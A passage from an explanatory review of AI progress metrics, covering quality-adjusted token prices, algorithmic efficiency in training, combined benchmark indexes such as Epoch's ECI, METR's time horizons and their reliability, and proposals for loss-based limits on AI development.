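| Study | What stays fixed | Price measured | Period | Yearly fall |
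|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Score of a notable model | Per token | 2021–2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman and Bye | Score | Per test question | 2023–2026 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score | Whole test | 2024–2025 | 5× to 12× |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability and other features | Per token | 2024–2026 | 3.4× |
| Zhu | Capability | Per token | 2025–2026 | 1.7× |
| Du | Market tier | Per token | 2020–2026 | 1.6× to 1.9× |

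The studies in the upper half of the table track the price of the cheapest adequate model, so a single very cheap release can change their estimates greatly. The two hedonic indexes average over many models, including overpriced ones. A developer looking for the cheapest way to do a routine job can therefore expect savings closer to those in the upper rows, if the cheaper model can do the job. The hedonic indexes are more suitable for deflating a country's spending on AI.

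### Prices in 2026

The two kinds of measure seem to give different results for 2026. In Zhu's index, quality-adjusted prices rose by an estimated 5% between January and July, and the interval excludes a fall as fast as the average for the whole period. But in August, Benjamin Dichter wrote in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was accelerating.

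Both could be right, because releases such as GPT-5.6 Luna sharply reduced the lowest price of an old score while most models on sale kept their prices. The units also differ, since Dichter used the cost of a completed task and Zhu's main index uses the price of a token. Zhu also tried to build a per-task index but could not establish whether it had fallen. The only token counts available dated from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens.

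In 2026, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, ten times its price for the smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-4 cost $60 per million in 2023, so the price of a token from a leading model changed little in three years. However, the newer model can do far more with each token and often generates many more of them.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) combine a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware with the threefold algorithmic gain from Gundlach and colleagues. They conclude that the computing cost of a fixed AI job will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The researchers describe a world in which almost anyone could afford AI projects on the scale of those that recently proved major theorems.

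Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones over ten years. If algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond were 1.5-fold a year, the lower end of the interval, the same job would still cost about $300,000. At 6.8-fold, the upper end, it would cost less than ten cents. The trend comes from only 19 months of prices. In Epoch AI's data, the cost of a given score also falls more slowly as the score gets older, so assuming a constant rate for ten years may be optimistic.

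The forecast concerns work that AI can already do at some price. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems may need much more computing, and that many customers may have to pay for it. For example, if attackers use the latest model, a company gains little by defending its network with last year's model at a tenth of the price.

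## The computing needed to train a model to a fixed level

Token prices measure what it costs to run a finished model. The computing needed to train one can fall at a different rate.

AI researchers often combine progress in hardware and software into one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of FLOP a developer performs, and algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to a base year. Suppose efficiency triples every year. A result that took 10²⁴ FLOP in the base year then takes 10²⁴ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, four years later. A developer who still uses 10²⁴ FLOP at that point can get a result that would have taken 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year.

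This multiplication is valid only if better algorithms help small and large training runs by the same factor. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that the most important improvements help by a factor that depends on the size of the run.

### Image recognition

The simplest way to measure training efficiency is to choose an old result and see how much compute newer methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet by retraining 15 popular models. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 2.3% of the compute used to train AlexNet itself, a 44-fold gain. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

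The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the choice of target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that an easier or harder target could change the rate by about a factor of ten. Early programs can reach an easy target with a little more compute than newer ones, so the newer algorithms seem to add little. For a hard target, early programs might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, as an old chess program does to match a modern one.

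Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used the whole range of published accuracies on ImageNet. In their equation, accuracy is the product of two terms, one for compute and one for the number of training images. The compute term rises with

C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

One more year adds 0.159 to C. Multiplying the compute by 2.8 adds about the same amount, since 0.154 × ln(2.8) ≈ 0.159. A year of better algorithms therefore had about the same effect as 2.8 times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halved roughly every eight months. The paper's headline estimate is nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.4-fold and eightfold.

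Part of this uncertainty comes from the number of coefficients. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to random resamples of their data, about 5% of the samples gave unrealistic values for the effect of training images. To correct this, they added prior assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero.

They also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to higher accuracy. The estimates depend on which of the three changes first, so they averaged over every possible order. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which used far more compute and data.

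### How a scaling law separates algorithms from compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is an equation for how the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one, often called the Chinchilla law:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

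N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the law also predicts the lowest loss for any given amount of compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from this law and let how efficiently models use parameters and data change over time. If a 2022 model reaches a loss that would have taken ten times as much compute with 2018 methods, they attribute the factor of ten to better algorithms. Across hundreds of models, the compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

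This method measures algorithmic progress only indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that it is a residual, like the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. Any error in estimating how much compute helps therefore distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. The error could be large, because developers tend to use their newest methods in their biggest training runs. The economist Parker Whitfill found that correcting for this could make the measured progress about ten times smaller.

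### Steeper curves

Hans Gundlach, who led the study of falling prices for fixed test scores, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small model to see how much worse it got. The model was a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters.

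Most of the improvements were modest. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, made training 1.17 times as efficient. A newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient, and a change to how the network rescales its internal signals made it 1.87 times as efficient. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%.

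The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a modern Transformer 3.43 times as efficient as a version close to the 2017 original. When the researchers reverted all four components together, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, or 2.7 times by another calculation. They suggest that an old component might work worse in a modern model than in the original, as a Model T engine might in a modern car.

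Adding published estimates for tokenizers, training data and mixture-of-experts designs still gave a total below 100-fold. To look for the rest, the team trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in sequence and carries a running memory of it. The team fitted each type of network with a curve of this form:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

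On a logarithmic plot this is a straight line, and α is its steepness. An improvement that only shifts the line saves the same proportion of compute at every size of training run, while one that makes it steeper saves a larger proportion as runs get bigger. The fitted α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers therefore made the line much steeper, whereas later refinements to the Transformer mostly shifted it.

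The fitted curves for the LSTM and the early Transformer imply these ratios:

| Compute used by the Transformer | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 times as much |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 14 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 130 times as much |
| 10²² FLOP | 1,300 times as much |

The other change that depends strongly on scale is a better balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional compute for a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law, the model would instead be 2.8 times as large, with 3.5 times as much data. The extra compute needed under the 2020 rule keeps growing as very large training runs get larger.

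The first version of the study attributed a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to the changes it covered. The two changes that depend on scale contributed about 2,700-fold, and those that help equally at any size contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6. The revised version lowers the total to 3,360-fold, the product of roughly 352-fold from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the better balance and the same 2.6-fold from the rest. A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years averages only 9% a year.

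These totals apply to training runs of about 10²² FLOP, roughly the scale of 2023. The researchers' models had at most 29 million parameters, so the result extends their curves by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in steepness therefore have large effects. Changing the difference in α by 25% while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP moves the total from 3,360-fold to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also scale better than they did here, since researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers but have rarely tried to tune large LSTMs.

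The exact total is therefore doubtful, but the experiments support the main finding. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute even within the range the team tested, and the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in every version of the sensitivity test. Someone training tiny models gained far less from the same decade of research than a large company did. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 14-fold advantage is smaller than the 32-fold gain that a doubling of hardware every two years would give over ten years.

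### Which algorithm to compare with

If a better algorithm helps more at larger scale, efficiency can appear to grow even when nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, with more compute each year. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because it is always about twice as efficient as that model.

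Comparing with LSTMs shows how much worse off the developer would be with the methods of 2012, but comparing with ordinary Transformers is more relevant to whether current research is still improving the algorithms. The two-match chess test has the same difficulty, because a new program's advantage depends on how much computing both programs get.

A company can reduce the problem by comparing each year's methods with the previous year's, as in a chained index. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train its 2025 model and 3 × 10²⁵ to train its 2026 model. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. The company then trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed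 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, a 2.5-fold gain.

The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the larger training run. Davidson guesses that AI companies use something like the first calculation, and that it overstates progress only slightly because compute grows much less in a year than it did in the decade between LSTMs and today's models. The guess is reasonable, but only the companies have the figures to check it.

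### Better data and distillation

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data, partly because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different texts. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided this problem by comparing models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

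Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. The parts of the Transformer also gave a smaller combined gain than their separate estimates suggest.

Data may not matter more than recipes for the largest models. Patel and Han argue that small models benefit more from careful filtering of their training text because they have little capacity, while many recipe changes exist to keep very large training runs from failing. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably because the tests consist mostly of questions in ordinary English.

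The main estimates compare as follows, with halving times converted to yearly factors:

| Study | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2022 | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, at the compute of 2023 | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
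| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores, at 10¹⁹ FLOP or less | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |

Combined benchmark scores give a higher estimate, about sixfold a year. Patel and Han expected their own rate to be low because their models were small and they left out tokenizers and newly created data. They also cite a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for Ho's threefold estimate, wide enough to include every rate in the table.

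Whether better data should count as algorithmic progress depends on the purpose of the measurement. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts it, along with training techniques, because both let a developer reach the same result with less compute. That is the right choice for estimating what a model will cost to train. For predicting future progress, it helps to keep data separate, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by selecting better from a fixed archive.

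The two are not always separable, though. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning, which began to work well on language models partly because of new algorithms. It also needed models that already got some answers right, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and much of that ability came from their training data.

Distillation makes training compute harder to count, because the small model depends on compute already used to train a larger one. Suppose reaching a certain score from scratch takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a small one that reaches the score with only 10²³. Efficiency has risen tenfold if only the small model's training is counted, but training both models took about ten times as much compute as reaching the score from scratch.

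Distillation does save compute for a company that needed the large model anyway, and for a competitor that can buy its outputs. But no one could have trained the small model this way before the large one existed. Estimates that include distilled models therefore describe how little compute others need to follow the frontier, and they overstate the reduction in compute for a developer trying to get there first.

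### What developers reported in late 2026

AI companies rarely publish the compute behind their models, so outsiders have to fit equations to incomplete data. In November 2026 OpenAI released some of its internal measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI, and gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a commentary for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

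OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own software, which it had kept out of the training data. The acceleration could have come from larger training runs, better methods or more code in the training data. Each would lower the loss, so the loss alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models could have used more,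 since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

A rough calculation makes Kaplan's statement plausible. The largest training runs of 2023 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 used less than ten times as much. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they contributed a factor of 27 over those three years. On a logarithmic scale, that is at least 59% of the growth in effective compute. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, the factor would be only 3.9 and the minimum share would be 37%. The largest runs of 2023 were not necessarily Anthropic's, so the comparison may also mix companies.

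Kaplan's statement is consistent with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, who studied a different period and a narrower kind of progress. Their experiments cover methods up to 2023 and omit reinforcement learning, which has since added much to what models can do. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though each answer takes more computing to produce. Developers in 2026 were also already training at the large scales where scale-dependent improvements help most.

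Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The scaling experiments suggest that one reason is that a method that helps only in large training runs can look useless in a small test, so researchers may need a great deal of compute to discover that an algorithm reduces the compute needed for training.

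## Scales for what AI models can do: time horizons and combined benchmark scores

Estimates of falling prices and training compute depend on tests that can distinguish good models from better ones. Epoch AI finds that AI benchmarks tend to saturate, and so stop making this distinction, within one to three years. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, rose from 43.9% to 90.2%. They can't rise much further, because faulty questions put the practical ceiling near 93%. FrontierMath's problems are much harder, but the best models had reached 94% on them by September 2026.

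No single test works for every model since GPT-4, because old models score close to zero on the new tests and new models score close to the maximum on the old ones. Epoch AI addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The evaluator METR instead rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

### Joining benchmarks through shared models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

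expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This works like the Elo formula for chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

In an invented example, models X and Y have scores on an easy test and a hard one, while Z has a score only on the hard one.

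| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | Not taken | 88% | 3 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. If we do this with the easy test, a model's ability is the logit of its score on that test, which is about 1 for X and 2 for Y. Y scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty equals Y's ability, 2. X's ability is one unit below that difficulty. Its score of 12% on the hard test has a logit of about −2, so the test's slope is 2. Z's score of 88% on the hard test has a logit of about 2. Dividing by the slope puts Z one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3.

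The formula predicts that Z would score 95% on the easy test, only seven points more than Y, whereas Z leads Y by 38 points on the hard test. The combined scale can register this improvement after the easy test has saturated, but like a chained index, it depends on a link between the two tests, which X and Y provide. If Z's developers had trained it on problems very like those in the hard test, the scale would overestimate Z's ability, and Z would have no other score to reveal the error.

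The real data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores at once. The estimated ability was 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.28 for o1 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

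The rise seems to have sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence by itself, since the same method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI also finds that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. It may not extend to every kind of work, because the three measures on which Epoch AI found it mostly cover programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

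### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale that uses larger numbers, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), calculated from 41 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 that November. Epoch AI estimates that top scores have risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering.

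Progress may have accelerated again since then. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal research in November 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

ECI points are hard to interpret by themselves, so Epoch AI also shows what score to expect on each benchmark at a given ECI. For example, GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, solved 8% of FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini, at 142.0, solved 19% of it and 78% of the much easier AIME practice problems. A difference of three points can therefore more than double the score on a hard test but barely change it on a test that both models have nearly mastered.

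The Rosetta Stone paper also uses the combined scale to estimate algorithmic progress. Its sixfold yearly gain comes from this equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability more compute adds, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models, because each generation includes models of several sizes trained with the same methods. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's increase through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

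Because k is estimated from only three generations, the plausible gain ranges from none to 50-fold a year. The estimate is fourfold from Llama 2 alone and 20-fold from Llama 3.1. The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict. If the central estimate is right, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute gained about 0.3 units of ability a year, slightly more than half the growth of the frontier.

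### A scale without natural units

A gain of 0.55 units a year looks like steady progress, but the paper also converts ability into METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

By this formula, a model that gains 0.55 units can do tasks 7.6 times as long. The same models therefore improve linearly in combined score and exponentially in time horizon. The conversion fits METR's measurements fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but that doesn't show which scale measures ability itself.

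Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can show that progress is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger step than another. That would require a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Zhu's price index was sensitive to the choice of benchmarks for the same reason.

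Despite Lewis's objection, the combined scale can still rank models that never took the same test, and it accurately predicts scores on most well-covered benchmarks. But claims about acceleration need support from measures that use different units.

A single number also hides differences between models of similar overall ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The researchers also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

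### Timing people

METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easy to understand, the time skilled people take to complete a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. The difficulty of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times of people who tested the task.

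An AI model then makes six attempts at each task, using tools such as a command line. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and s describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR calculates an 80% horizon from the same curve.

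*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures imply that s is about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours, and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

Someone who can't easily check the model's work may care more about the 99% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But a user who needs 80% reliability can delegate only much shorter tasks than one who accepts 50%.

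The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Models that succeed at a task usually finish it several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

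### From two seconds to 27 hours

These are some of the 50% horizons that METR has estimated:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Best public model | March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public model, newer tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

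The time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or 3.6-fold growth a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but estimated growth since 2023 was faster, with a doubling every 131 days, or 6.9-fold growth a year. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by November the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

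METR added harder tasks for the November estimates, so the last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others. An increase from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months. That is slower than METR's own estimate, but two endpoints from different task sets aren't enough to tell whether that estimate is too fast.

The trend is now a common basis for forecasts, and Tadepalli uses it to estimate how quickly AI can take over research tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), written after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, says this forecast already seemed much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but the harder tasks make it difficult to say which judgment was better.

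### How accurate the horizons are

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and Cotra points out that METR more often had to estimate human times for the longest ones. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, it has too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks.

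The statistical method also matters more near saturation. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Adding long tasks would help but is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

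Errors in the human timings affect the horizon much more than the doubling time. If METR overestimated every task's length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more realistic assumptions about the timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

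That check does not rule out one bias in the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Each doubling of a time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks took people with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

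The Rosetta Stone conversion gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 about 46 minutes, so the best models passed through most of this easy range between early 2023 and late 2024. Some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect METR's choice of tasks. But horizons have since kept doubling at least as quickly on tasks where each doubling should take more improvement, so Fithian's result makes the recent growth more impressive.

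### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have results that a program can score. Employees usually have less complete instructions but know more about the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the graph often imply that it does.

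Automatic scoring can also count unusable work as a success. Project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result, and its original study found that models did worse on messier tasks.

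In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that an 80% horizon estimated from a model's ECI score is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed for the same model on real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also compares the companies' figures with the best models of September 2026, whose estimated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The companies' own 80% horizons were therefore about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

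These ratios partly reflect the conversion from ECI to hours, because Naam did not compare real work with horizons that METR had measured directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks in a company's records may be impossible for anyone. If real work lagged benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, it would be about five doublings behind, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the lag is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but this is the right kind of evidence for testing whether the horizon predicts useful work.

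METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat METR's human testers at coding and optimisation. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

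Those results explain why METR says capabilities are getting harder to measure. A program can check whether code runs, but only experts can decide whether a new evaluation is useful, and they may disagree. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though with time horizons of different lengths. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

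### What a long task costs

METR limits how much text a model can generate during an attempt, then checks whether the limit was high enough. It wants to know what the model can do without a tight limit, so the time horizon is closer to a measure of frontier capability than of performance on a fixed budget. Part of the horizon's growth may come from spending more on each task, which METR's David Rein discusses in an interview in episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026).

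Toby Ord's point about running costs applies here, because the company pays again for every long task. In an invented example, a person charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $10. If the model's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, a 27-hour task costs $270, while the person charges $2,700. If the model's cost rises with the square of the length, the same task costs $7,290. Costs can grow this quickly when a model rereads all its earlier work at each step, although developers can reduce this expense.

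In the second case, the model has a 27-hour horizon but is too expensive to use for tasks longer than ten hours. The price of a given result usually falls quickly, so Ord's concern matters most for the newest and longest tasks, and for forecasts based on the assumption that a new horizon is affordable right away.

Failed attempts also add to the cost, and a buyer can't assume that each success at the 50% horizon will take two attempts on average. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts helps only with the mixed group, and the buyer may not know in advance which tasks belong to it.

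Researchers could instead report a time horizon at a fixed price, such as the longest task that a model completes half the time for $10. Unlike growth in METR's horizon, growth in this one would show how much more a customer could do with the same money.

### Proposals for pacing AI development

Capability measures may also help decide when AI companies should slow down. When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss, he proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea in December 2026 and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

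First, pretraining loss doesn't include what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. OpenAI's models show larger differences:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
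|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. A limit based only on loss (the error in predicting text) would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable by this score.

A limit would have other drawbacks. Companies could respond by altering how they train a model or format the test, which would change the loss. They might also shift more effort to reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover and which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Because companies measure loss on their own code, outsiders can compare how quickly it falls at each company but can't tell whether one company's model has a lower loss than another's.

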